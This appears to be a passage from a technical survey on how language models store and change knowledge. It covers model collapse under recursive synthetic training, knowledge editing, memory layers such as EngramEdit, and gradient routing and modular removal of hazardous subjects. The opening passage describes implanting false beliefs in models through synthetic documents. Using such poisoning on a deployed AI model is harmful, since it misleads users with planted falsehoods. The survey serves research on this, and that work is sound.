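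As with the biographies, varied text made a fact usable. Slocum and colleagues also tested which features of the documents matter. They started with poor documents, which had inconsistencies, vague references to the fact and leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]", and had a language model improve one aspect at a time. Making the documents more consistent with the invented situation, or making them state the fact more directly, produced large gains, while making them more realistic helped much less.

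The apparent authority of the source made little difference either. The researchers replaced the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones or believable invented ones, or removed them. A person would consider such details when deciding whether to believe a report, but the effect on these models apparently depended mainly on how clearly and consistently the text repeated the claim. A developer therefore can't count on a low-quality source to limit the damage from false data.

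A 2026 follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get a similar effect without training a new model for each fact. It trained a model on synthetic documents with the relevant fact in the prompt, so that users could later install a belief by stating it there. This worked better than stating the fact to the original model. In longer conversations, however, the model dropped the belief under pushback more easily than it dropped one implanted by ordinary synthetic-document training. This difference can't be attributed only to using prompts instead of weights, because the ordinary method used 10,000 documents for each fact and the new one kept about 200 to 500.

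Those 10,000 documents are part of the price. A weight edit takes seconds, while this method needs a long writing job and a training run for every change. Many documents about one surprising claim also seem likely to leak, given what a single text about vermilion could do. And tests of how deeply a model believes the new fact don't measure whether the old one is gone. (Repeated training on model-written text carries a separate risk, the loss of rare content.)

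### When control of the data is enough

Data-level control works best when the goal can be stated as what the model should or should not know. To keep a model from learning an isolated fact, a developer has to remove the text that reveals it, and how training then arranges the weights doesn't matter. The arrangement matters somewhat more when the goal is to make a fact widely usable. Varied and consistent text doesn't determine which weights will change, but it rules out many of the arrangements in which the model can give the answer only after one particular sentence.

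Changing the training data works poorly when everything else should stay the same. Text about Lyon does not show which other answers share weights with the one it changes. A developer can add examples of answers to preserve, as with the clean data for emergent misalignment, but these only constrain behaviour near the examples. Whether an example is near enough depends on the model's representations, so choosing the data well requires measuring those representations. Even then, the training method can change the result, as it did when Sun and colleagues discarded the largest weight changes.

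This suggests that controlling the training data gives only partial control over how a model's knowledge is arranged. That control is strongest before training, when there are no existing connections through which a change could have unexpected effects. In the made-up example where France's capital moves, the most dependable data-level method would be to correct every relevant passage and retrain the whole model, which is what knowledge editing is meant to avoid.

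## Model collapse under repeated training on synthetic data

Synthetic-document fine-tuning trains a model once on text that another model wrote, but the process can also repeat. A developer trains a second model on the first model's output, then trains a third on the second model's output. This can happen without anyone planning it, because developers collect much of their training text from the web, and models now write some of that text.

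Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, gave the best-known warning about repeated training on synthetic data. They use the term "model collapse" for the damage that builds up as each generation of models trains on output from the one before. In early collapse, models lose rare content. In late collapse, their output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. Model collapse differs from the breakdown under repeated edits, in which an editor keeps changing the weights of a single model.

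### A Gaussian that narrows

The simplest model that can collapse is a normal (Gaussian) distribution, for example of people's heights. It has only two parameters, the mean and the variance. To fit it to n samples by maximum likelihood, we compute

μ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ

σ̂² = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ̂)²

We then draw n new samples from the fitted distribution, discard the old ones and fit again. The fitted mean lies in the middle of the samples that produced it, so they are closer to it, on average, than to the true mean. The fitted variance is therefore slightly too small. On average each round keeps a share 1 − 1/n of the variance, and t rounds keep

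(1 − 1/n)ᵗ

With 100 samples per round, this comes to about 37% after 100 rounds.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes the variance estimate correct on average, but it doesn't prevent collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, prove that the variance still falls to zero in practically every run. The average across runs stays constant only because a few runs have very large variances. The variance typically shrinks because each round multiplies it by a random factor, and a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original. With n = 100 samples per round, the median run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds with the corrected estimate, and about 13% with maximum likelihood, which divides by n.

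The mean also moves by a random amount in every round, until the variance is too small to move it further. By then the models produce almost the same height every time, and that height may differ from the original average.

Suresh and colleagues show that the number of rounds until collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples per round. With a million samples per round, 100 rounds would remove only about 0.01% of the variance on average.

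### A fact that disappears

Suppose that one in every 1,000 passages in a data set states a particular fact, and that a model reproduces this frequency perfectly. If the model generates 1,000 passages, the probability that none of them states the fact is

(1 − 1/1,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A second model that learns its frequencies only from these passages gives the fact a frequency of zero. If every later model trains only on its predecessor's output, the fact can't return.

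More frequent facts last longer. For a fact that appears λ times in the original data, Suresh and colleagues' results put the probability that it is still present after k rounds at about

1 − exp(−λgₖ), where g₁ = 1 and gₖ₊₁ = 1 − exp(−gₖ)

The number gₖ lies between 1/k and 3/k, so the time until a fact disappears is roughly proportional to how often it appeared at the start. The table gives the chance of survival calculated from the formula.

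| Appearances in the original data | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

Unlike a table of frequencies, a real language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any sentence, so a lost fact could reappear by chance. This is plausible for something guessable, such as the official language of a country, but very unlikely for a random telephone number. A language model can also lose a fact that is in its training data if the fact appears there too rarely.

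### Three sources of error

Both examples rely mainly on what Shumailov and colleagues call *statistical approximation error*. A finite sample misses some of what the model could have produced, and the next model can't learn what is missing. This error would vanish if the sample were infinite.

Two other kinds of error would remain. *Functional expressivity error* occurs when a model can't represent the data, such as when someone fits a single Gaussian to heights that form two separate groups. Without the other errors, it would occur only in the first generation, because the second would be fitting data produced by a single Gaussian. *Functional approximation error* comes from the training procedure, which may not find the best weights even with unlimited data and a large enough network.

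These errors can add to each other. A model that overfits may assign a high probability to text that its data don't support. It then generates such text, which the next model is trained on.

How a model generates text also matters. Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTIFAI* that common generation methods favour likely sequences instead of sampling in proportion to the model's probabilities. Even a perfect model would then write too much about common things and too little about rare ones. In the example above, the fact might have a frequency of 1 in 1,000 in the model but appear only 1 in 5,000 times in its output, which would raise the chance of losing it in one round from 37% to 82%.

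### The experiment with a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested repeated training on synthetic data with OPT-125m, an open 125-million-parameter model from Meta. They cut WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, into blocks of 64 tokens and fine-tuned the model on it. For every block, the fine-tuned model wrote the next 64 tokens, so a perfect model would have reproduced the original collection. They trained the next generation of the model on this output and repeated the process.

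They measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token, on real text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

When the later generations received no original data, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When a random 10% of the original data went into each generation's training set, and training lasted ten passes through the data instead of five, performance fell only slightly. (Elsewhere the paper gives 34 as the perplexity after fine-tuning on real text, down from 115 before it, and does not explain the difference between 34 and 20.)

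The sample outputs are more striking than the scores. Given a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model produced a muddled passage about revival architecture. Generation 5 produced a long list of languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalizing repeated phrases made the results worse, roughly doubling the perplexity.

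Over the generations, the models produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, but also more text that it would almost never have produced. Repeated training on synthetic data therefore introduced errors as well as reducing variety.

It is hard to say how quickly this would happen in other training setups. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for likely continuations and so probably speeds up the loss of rare content. But each generation started from a model trained on the real articles, which should slow that loss. They measured perplexity rather than knowledge, so the results don't show which facts the later models had lost.

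### Replacing old data or keeping it

Developers rarely throw away all their old data when they train a new model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares two workflows. In the "replace" workflow, each model trains only on the previous model's output. In the "accumulate" workflow, each model trains on the original data and the output of all earlier models.

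In one experiment, researchers trained successive generations of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, beginning with a collection of children's stories called TinyStories. Each generation was a new model trained from scratch. When each generation's synthetic stories replaced the earlier training data, the loss on test stories rose from round to round and the text became strange. In one third-generation story, a mother explains that "the lumber is special". When the synthetic stories were added to the earlier data instead, the loss stayed level or fell.

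Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might explain the difference. The researchers tested this by replacing the old data with a synthetic set that grew just as fast. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so keeping the original stories had a benefit beyond increasing the amount of data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories, so the experiment tests the effect of preserving a starting data set and provides little evidence about human writing in particular.

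A calculation for linear regression shows why accumulation helps. Suppose the true relationship between inputs and outputs has d coefficients. In each round, a model fitted to the earlier data generates T new outputs, with random noise of variance σ². The error of the first fitted model is

E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

With replacement, every round adds the same amount of error, so after n rounds

E_replace = n · E₁

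With accumulation, round i contributes only a fraction 1/i of the data. Its noise therefore moves the fitted coefficients 1/i as far, and adds 1/i² as much squared error:

E_accumulate = E₁ · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ (π²/6) · E₁

After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the first model's if new synthetic data replaces the old data each round, but only about 1.6 times if it is added to the old data. If the data set grew but was entirely synthetic, the error would be about five times the first model's and would keep rising.

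Accumulation also makes the rare fact more likely to survive. If the first model generates 1,000 passages and none of them contains it, the original passage is still in the pool. The fact's frequency falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and the next batch of 1,000 has a 39% chance of including it again.

Keeping all the data means that each round of training requires more computation. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025), Kazdan and colleagues (2025) therefore also considered a compromise, in which developers keep all the data but train on a fixed-size selection. Like Gerstgrasser and colleagues, they found that errors grow without limit when new data replaces the old, but stay bounded when data accumulates. The compromise protects rare facts less than training on everything does. After 100 equal batches, a random selection the size of one batch has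 a 1% chance of including any particular original passage.

### Different meanings of collapse

In apparent contrast to these results, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) proved that, in regression, a very small share of synthetic data can stop larger data sets from improving a model. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that a share of 0.1% can be enough, while Shabgahi and colleagues cite the same work for a figure of 1%.

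A simpler case illustrates how this can happen. Suppose we estimate average height from a database in which one entry in 1,000 comes from a faulty source that adds 10 cm. As the database grows, the random errors cancel, but the estimate settles 0.01 cm above the truth (10 / 1,000), and more data won't bring it closer. Nobody would notice this error until the estimate was already very good.

*Context Collapse* adds that larger models tend to make the problem worse until they are large enough to fit their training data exactly. Larger models have more capacity to learn the subtle flaws in synthetic data along with the real pattern.

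Much of the disagreement disappears once we compare what each group means by collapse.

| Source | What counts as collapse | When it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Rare content disappears, and later most variety | In the theory, always under full replacement |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Error keeps growing from round to round | Under replacement, but not accumulation |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | More data no longer reduces the error | Even with a tiny synthetic share |

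The regression with accumulated data avoids collapse in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' sense, because its error never exceeds 1.65 times the first model's. But its error never falls below the first model's, however much synthetic data the later rounds add, which is a failure by a definition like Dohmatob and colleagues'.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained networks to generate pictures of faces. With accumulation, the error rose much more slowly than with replacement. The later networks still produced varied faces, but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses and accessories. This looks like early collapse as Shumailov and colleagues define it, so whether accumulation prevented collapse here also depends on the definition.

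*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) is about this confusion. According to Shabgahi and colleagues, it criticises many earlier studies for unrealistic set-ups, such as training on synthetic data alone. That is a fair criticism of forecasts about commercial models, but it doesn't affect the mathematics of what happens when someone discards the old data.

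### Copying the training data

Variance may be a poor early warning of collapse. Shi and colleagues note that variance usually takes an enormous number of training rounds to become negligible, while the quality and diversity of generated images decline quickly. They studied diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, and found that these models moved from producing new images to copying their training images.

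Copying can be measured by averaging the distance between each generated image and the training image closest to it. A model that only copies its training images scores close to zero. In an experiment that began with 32,768 small photographs, every later model was trained only on its predecessor's output. The first models produced new images, but the score fell almost exponentially, and after several rounds the models could only copy. When the experiment began with 1,024 photographs, copying started in the first round.

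The number of training images stayed the same throughout, so the change can't be explained by having fewer images. The images had formed many tight clusters, while their overall range stayed fairly stable. Shi and colleagues measured how spread out the images were using entropy, which falls when neighbouring images get closer together. Across rounds and data sets of different sizes, entropy correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of the score. Variance predicted copying much less well, as one would expect if the clusters shrink but stay far apart.

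The same shift appeared when the researchers let data accumulate. Choosing training images that were far apart slowed the shift. It is uncertain whether language models go through a similar stage. If they do, a later model might repeat the sentences that state a fact but be unable to use the fact in any other way, like Allen-Zhu and Li's model when it was trained on only one version of each biography.

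### When accumulation is enough

A model trained on labels from other models can lose information before the final training begins. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) study systems that first choose which variables look relevant and then fit a model to only those. One of their data sets measures 4,088 genes in only 71 samples, so some selection is hard to avoid. When each generation of models provided the labels for the next, the selection drifted away from the one that real labels would have produced.

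A final model can't use a variable that the selection has dropped, even if it trains on perfect labels. Zhang and Chen show that accumulating data prevents this loss only if the relevant variables still rank above the irrelevant ones in the combined data and there are enough data to detect the difference. If the ranking has already reversed, more data can't correct it.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give an exact condition for the Gaussian. In their version, data accumulate and each new batch mixes real samples with samples from the current model. The fitting procedure treats them all alike, since nobody knows which are real. Let rₜ be the share of real samples in batch t, and wₜ the share of the whole pool that this batch makes up when it arrives. The fitted distribution approaches the true one if and only if

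r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + r₃w₃ + … = ∞

Each term wₜ measures how much new real data round t contributes relative to everything collected so far. With batches of equal size, wₜ is roughly proportional to 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so any fixed share of real data, even 1%, is enough.

The share of real data can even shrink towards zero, as long as it does so slowly. A share of 1/ln(t + 2) after t rounds shrinks slowly enough, but 1/√t shrinks too fast. After 10,000 rounds, these shares are about 11% and 1%. If the share shrinks too fast, the error levels off above zero. If no new real data arrive after the first batch, the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds twice its initial value.

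This seems to contradict Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that even a tiny share of synthetic data was enough to cause collapse. The results probably differ because the synthetic data come from different sources. Here the current model produces the data, which improve as the model does, whereas the faulty source in the height example never improves.

An estimate that eventually approaches the truth may not help much in practice. The next table shows how much larger the pool must be to halve the squared error of the estimated mean.

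| Synthetic share of each new batch | Growth needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | About 10¹⁵ times |

As long as less than half of each batch is synthetic, the error falls at the same rate as with real data alone, although it is larger by a constant factor. Beyond that point, the error falls much more slowly. Turgeman and Tirer also trained diffusion models on small photographs and saw a similar pattern. With any real data in each batch, image quality remained better than at the start. With a high synthetic share, however, it eventually stopped improving, which the theory doesn't predict.

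The criterion also concerns only a mean and a covariance, and both can be estimated very accurately even when a rare fact is missing. New real data help more directly because they can reintroduce the fact. If 100 of the 1,000 passages in each round are new human text, a fact with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of coming back in any round.

### Filtering and outside verification

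If developers could recognise synthetic text, they could leave it out. Turgeman and Tirer calculate how much this would help in their Gaussian setting. A pool of a million samples that is 90% synthetic contains about 100,000 real samples, but an estimate from the whole pool is only about as accurate as one from 100 real samples. Perfect detection would therefore make the data roughly 1,000 times as useful. When less than half of each batch is synthetic, the benefit stays limited however large the pool becomes.

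Detection is far from perfect, however, and watermarks that would identify a model's output are not in wide use. Shabgahi and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require anyone to label the text. They observed that a model predicts text it has generated with unusually high confidence. Their training program therefore ignores tokens that the model already finds very likely:

L = −log p if p ≤ γ, and 0 if p > γ

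Here p is the probability of the correct token, and γ is a threshold such as 0.9. Training then focuses on less predictable tokens, which are more likely to carry rare content.

They tested the method on Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models over six stages. At every stage, the current model rewrote all the earlier data and they added a fixed amount of new human text, so the share of human text fell from 100% to about a sixth. To test for facts, they wrote questions with one true and one false continuation and checked which the model gave a higher probability. After six stages, Llama 3.2 1B retained more facts from its Wikipedia text with the new loss than with the usual one. Across their tests, models trained with the new loss could take in more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before performance fell below a set level.

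This is closer to a test of stored knowledge than perplexity is, although choosing between two continuations is easier than recalling a fact. The threshold also has to be set carefully, because in a Gaussian simulation a slightly lower value made the variance grow without limit instead of shrinking.

Verification, unlike filtering by origin, accepts synthetic text if an outside check confirms it, for example when a program passes its tests or a statement matches a database. If 20% of the factual statements a model generates are wrong, and a checker catches 95% of the wrong ones without rejecting any right ones, only about 1.2% of the accepted statements are wrong. Feng and colleagues (2024) argue that scaling up with synthetic data "requires verification".

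Checking synthetic data can remove false statements but can't restore rare facts that the model never generates. A checker may speed up the loss of rare facts if it recognises common ones more reliably, because it then rejects true statements about obscure subjects. Verification also has to bring in information from outside the training loop, because a second model trained on the same synthetic text may share the first one's mistakes.

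### What collapse implies about stored knowledge

Model collapse can happen without shared weights, so it doesn't by itself show that knowledge in neural networks is entangled, even though training on new text appears to destroy old facts. A Gaussian collapses in the same way, and it has no facts that share weights. The discrete example doesn't need shared weights either, because each fact has its own frequency.

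Even a knowledge graph, which stores each fact in its own record, would lose facts if it were repeatedly rebuilt from its own output. Suppose a company uses a graph of 1,000 triples to answer 1,000 queries, each about one triple chosen at random, then deletes the graph and rebuilds it from the answers. About 368 triples would be missing because no query covered them, although nobody had edited any of them.

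Entanglement could still influence which facts a language model loses. A network that has learned a general pattern might reconstruct facts that fit it, but it would have no such way to recover an isolated fact. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* offers some theoretical support for this kind of reconstruction. It describes simple networks that learn from each other's output over many generations and can settle on a stable, structured data set. The result still needs to be extended to more realistic networks, and it concerns regular patterns rather than facts such as a person's birth date.

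When a new model is trained from scratch on its predecessor's samples, it inherits only what those samples express. The predecessor may recall a fact perfectly when asked, but if none of the generated text depends on that fact, the successor cannot learn it. Samples can express more than a reader would notice. In subliminal learning, for example, a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output, although that effect concerned a general trait and not a particular fact.

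*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible. This is true when the only training data available is the model's own output, since further sampling from a collapsed model cannot reliably recover the lost facts. Anyone who still has the original text can recover them by training a new model on it.

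## Designs that keep facts separable

Ordinary training lets every passage change weights throughout the network, so unrelated facts end up sharing the same weights. Developers can instead keep facts outside the weights, give the model a memory with known addresses, or control which weights a passage may change. These designs all make some knowledge easier to edit or remove, but they have drawbacks.

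### Facts kept outside the weights

In retrieval, a program keeps facts as text in a separate store. When a user asks a question, the program searches the store and adds the best matches to the prompt. It often searches by turning the question and every stored passage into vectors, then picking the passages whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the question's vector.

When facts are kept in a store of text passages, someone can change the recorded capital of France to Lyon by replacing one passage, and the others stay as they were. The store can also be a knowledge graph.

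Finding the right record by text search is less certain than with a graph query, which refers to France by an identifier. A question about the country where Anna works doesn't resemble the sentence "Acme has its headquarters in Turin", so a single search may miss it. The program would have to find Anna's employer first and then search for its headquarters.

Edit memories hold only corrections, which Ren and colleagues note can take the form of text, vectors or small models. In SERAC, a system from 2022, a trained classifier estimates whether a question falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, a second, smaller model answers with the edit as part of its input. Otherwise the original model answers. GRACE works inside one layer. For each edit it stores an activation kᵢ as a key, a radius εᵢ and a replacement output vᵢ. If h is the current activation and kᵢ the nearest key, then

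output = vᵢ if ‖h − kᵢ‖ ≤ εᵢ, and the layer's usual output otherwise

A small radius protects other facts but misses rewordings, which is probably why GRACE's edits hardly worked beyond the original wording in tests by Ren and colleagues. A larger radius would cover more rewordings, but also more questions about other facts.

The old fact is still in the weights, so it can conflict with the retrieved text. Suppose that without the text, the model assigns "Paris" 20 times the probability of "Lyon", and that adding the text multiplies the odds of "Lyon" by 100. The odds are then 5 to 1 in favour of "Lyon", so about one sampled answer in six is still "Paris". Real models don't combine the two sources this neatly, but the example shows why a correct search can still lead to a wrong answer. Training a model to rely more on retrieved text would help, but it would also make the model more likely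 to repeat errors in that text.

Deleting a record has a similar limit. If someone removes the passage about Lyon without replacing it, the model goes back to answering "Paris". The store fully controls a fact only if the weights don't also contain it.

A developer can reduce this duplication by training the model to look facts up. The training program inserts a database query and its result wherever the text needs a fact, and leaves the retrieved tokens out of the loss:

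L = −Σ log pₜ, summed over the tokens t that did not come from the database

The model is then not directly trained to memorise "Paris" after "The capital of France is". It may still learn the fact from sentences without a lookup, such as one that places the French parliament in Paris. The model also has to recognise when it needs a lookup, and it loses the fact whenever the database is unavailable.

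### Memories inside the model

A memory layer gives a network a large table of keys and values. The model computes a query from the residual stream vector, finds the few keys that match it best and returns a weighted sum of their values:

y = Σ aᵢvᵢ, summed over the best-matching entries

where the weights aᵢ reflect the strength of each match. An MLP layer also adds up values, but here all the other entries contribute exactly zero. Work on such layers goes back at least to 2019. They make it easy to see which entries an answer used, though two facts with similar queries can still share entries.

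DeepSeek's Engram, from 2026, has a table of learned vectors that the model looks up directly by n-gram, a sequence of n tokens. If each word is one token, the n-grams of two to four tokens ending at "France" in "The capital of France is" are "of France", "capital of France" and "The capital of France". The model looks up the vector for each and uses it in the rest of its computation. A gate can reduce the contribution of a vector that doesn't fit the context.

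*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test in which switching off Engram's memory severely reduced performance on factual questions, but the model could still mostly understand and reason about information in the prompt. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use related designs, so this kind of memory is not limited to laboratory experiments.

Unlike ordinary models, such a model has an index, but it indexes phrases rather than facts. The phrase "of France" appears in questions about the capital, the president and the rivers, and someone can ask about the capital without using any of the three phrases above. The tables are also hashed to save space, so unrelated phrases sometimes share an entry.

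### How EngramEdit writes a fact

EngramEdit, the method that Cai and colleagues propose, changes only the phrase memory. For the edit to France's capital, it works as follows:

1. The model writes four rewordings of the prompt. It mainly varies the words just before "France", because those determine which phrases the model looks up there.
2. The program freezes all the weights and searches for a vector δ that makes the model answer "Lyon" when added to the memory's output at "France". This resembles ROME's search, except that the same δ has to work for all the wordings.
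3. The program lists the phrases that each wording looks up and calculates how to change their vectors.

In the simplest version, where the memory adds up the vectors it finds, the last step is to

minimise Σₚ ‖Σⱼ uⱼ − δₚ‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

The inner sum covers the phrases in wording p, uⱼ is the change to phrase j, and δₚ is the change required for wording p. The program solves for a batch of facts at once, so a phrase shared by several facts gets one change that is a compromise among them. The penalty λⱼ is larger for short and common phrases because they appear in more unrelated text.

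For one wording, the solution gives each phrase a share of δ proportional to 1/λⱼ. With the paper's default penalties for length, and leaving frequency aside, λ is 0.41 for "of France", 0.11 for "capital of France" and 0.06 for "The capital of France". The phrases therefore receive about 8%, 31% and 57% of δ, or 97% in total after rounding. A question that begins "The currency of France" contains only "of France", so its memory output shifts by 8% of the intended change.

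Other wordings lack this protection. In "We know that France's capital is" and "We know that France's currency is", the phrases that end at "France" are identical, so an edit that changes them shifts both outputs at that word equally, as a ROME edit would.

EngramEdit stores its changes in a separate list keyed by exact phrase, which avoids hash collisions between edits. It leaves the original tables unchanged, so edits are easy to undo. After 2,000 edits, Cai and colleagues switched off the changes for the fact they were testing, fewer than five on average. The model had favoured the new answer on 5,850 prompts, and it stopped doing so on 5,228 of them. Switching off the same number of unrelated changes affected none of these prompts. Because the edits can be undone this way, they suppress the old fact without erasing it.

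### EngramEdit against weight edits

Cai and colleagues ran all their experiments on LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in the phrase memory. Unlike Engram, this memory averages the vectors it looks up without gating them, so the results may not carry over to gated memories. The model is also a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its MLP layers into many smaller networks, called experts, and uses a router to pick a few of them for each token.

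The table shows percentages after 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. MoEEdit adapts the kind of calculation used in ROME and MEMIT to experts. "Memory fine-tuning" directly trains the phrase vectors at the subject, without EngramEdit's joint calculation.

| Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| Fine-tuning of experts | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
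| MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Memory fine-tuning | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

Both methods that changed only the memory kept locality close to its original level. The rewordings account for much of EngramEdit's lead in generalization. EngramEdit scored 75.0% without them, and memory fine-tuning rose to 90.7% with them.

These tests are fairly lenient. An edit passes if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it would write something else. Cai and colleagues also left out AlphaEdit, the weight editor that lasted longest in earlier tests, because its update rule doesn't apply directly to experts.

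On MQuAKE's multi-step questions, EngramEdit barely beat fine-tuning when the model answered directly, with about 6.0% of answers correct against 5.7%. When the model wrote out its reasoning, EngramEdit still got only about 25% right, compared with 8.5% for fine-tuning, the next best method. A written step such as "The headquarters of Acme are in" contains phrases that the edit has changed, while the question about Anna doesn't.

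After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six tests of general ability. Each test had only 100 questions. The largest drop was in recognising whether two sentences mean the same thing.

### What still leaks

Shared phrases cause most of the remaining errors. Cai and colleagues checked 17,534 prompts about other facts that the model had answered correctly before the 2,000 CounterFact edits. After the edits, it got 567 (3.2%) wrong. In about 80% of these failures, the prompt contained phrases that had been changed only for other edits, not for the one it was meant to test.

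Edits can interfere with each other in the same way. In a run of 5,000 edits, 433 facts shared at least one changed phrase with another edited fact, and this group contained 48 of the 49 edits that failed on their own prompts. Some rewordings also contain none of the phrases changed for their fact, so the edit does not affect them. These were fewer than 2% of the test rewordings but accounted for half the failures to generalise.

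EngramEdit's locality results are less favourable on the second data set, ZsRE. After 2,000 edits, it had lost about 13% of the model's correct predictions on unrelated questions, compared with about 6% for MoEEdit. Confining an edit to the memory therefore doesn't guarantee less damage than a weight edit.

### Choosing where training puts knowledge

Gradient routing uses ordinary weights but controls which of them each passage can change. In its simplest form, every training step becomes

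w ← w − η · m(w, x) · ∂L/∂w

where the mask m is 1 if passage x may change weight w and 0 if it may not. LACUNA used a similar restriction to plant facts for testing unlearning. Here the purpose is to gather a whole subject in weights that someone can later delete.

In one of the first language-model experiments with this method, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (*Gradient Routing*, 2024) confined what a 303-million-parameter model learned from predicting the word "California" to one entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed there. They call this absorption. Once part of a network specialises in a subject, related text tends to use and change the same part, even if that text is unlabelled.

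Absorption matters because labels are never complete. When a filter misses a passage about biology, the model learns from it normally. With gradient routing, much of what the model learns from a missed passage may still end up in the weights that will be deleted.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured this with an improved version called selective gradient masking. The 2024 method blocked gradients at the activations, which also disturbed the gradients of other weights. The new one computes all the gradients normally, then sets those of the protected weights to zero. In one test, the researchers trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, with the labels removed from 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish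 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. However, two languages are easier to separate than most subjects.

They then tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. In every layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons. Training on articles labelled as biology, 3.7% of the text, updated only those weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they set the reserved weights to zero so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. They trained the whole model as usual on the remaining articles.

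After deletion, the model predicted biology text worse than models with the same general performance that were trained without the biology articles. It needed 350 steps of further training to reach normal performance on biology, the same number as a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the activations for unwanted text, needed only 50.

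### Removable modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small separate module for each restricted subject to every MLP layer. The layer's output is

h_out = E_core(h) + Σᵢ mᵢEᵢ(h)

where mᵢ is 1 if module i is switched on and 0 if it is off. Text about virology always changes the virology module, but changes the shared weights only some of the time. One training run therefore produces a model that an operator can offer with or without each subject. Training a separate filtered model for each of five combinations would cost five times as much.

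They measured what share of an ordinary model's training compute would have been enough to reach the same loss. In a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the share was 94% for general stories, compared with 96% for filtered models. For stories about a deadline, one of the removed topics, it was 61%, compared with 65% with filtering. The shares for removed topics stay well above zero, presumably because children's stories have so much language in common.

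Roland and colleagues report that the method continued to match filtering closely as models grew to five billion parameters. The gap between filtered and ordinary models widened with size on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others. Removal also lasted better under further training than unlearning did, although the test used only about half a million tokens per subject.

All these methods have to be in place before training starts, but Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move knowledge within mixture-of-experts models that were already trained. Their method, REX, adds eight experts to each layer, copied from the experts used more for hazardous text than for general text. It then trains only the new experts on hazardous text and only the old ones on general text, while the router learns to send each kind of text to the matching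 experts. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses a light version of RMU to remove remaining hazardous knowledge.

For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the table gives accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology and on MMLU. Guessing would give 25% on both.

| Model | Hazardous biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| REX, new experts in place | 80.8 | 80.1 |
| REX, new experts deleted | 32.4 | 77.2 |
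| RMU alone | 44.1 | 82.4 |

Putting the new experts back restores nearly all the hazardous knowledge, so much of it depends on them. But the clean-up also matters. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the experts lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU clean-up then lowered it to 29.6%.

Ordinary fine-tuning on other text raised the biology score to 78.3% for RMU alone but only to 42.8% for REX. But Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the REX model with its extra experts in place and deleted them afterwards. This is a good test of further training by the developer, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone fine-tuned the released model.

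### The price of separation

A model that kept its facts perfectly separate might know less and generalise worse. Overlapping keys let the same number of weights store far more facts, and shared weights let a network apply what it learns about one thing to similar things, as in the 1986 example of chimpanzees and gorillas.

In EngramEdit, Cai and colleagues ran a small-scale test that varied which phrase lengths an edit could change, because longer phrases are more specific to a fact.

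| Tokens in the phrases changed | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 87.4 |
| 3 | 90.3 | 83.2 | 86.6 |
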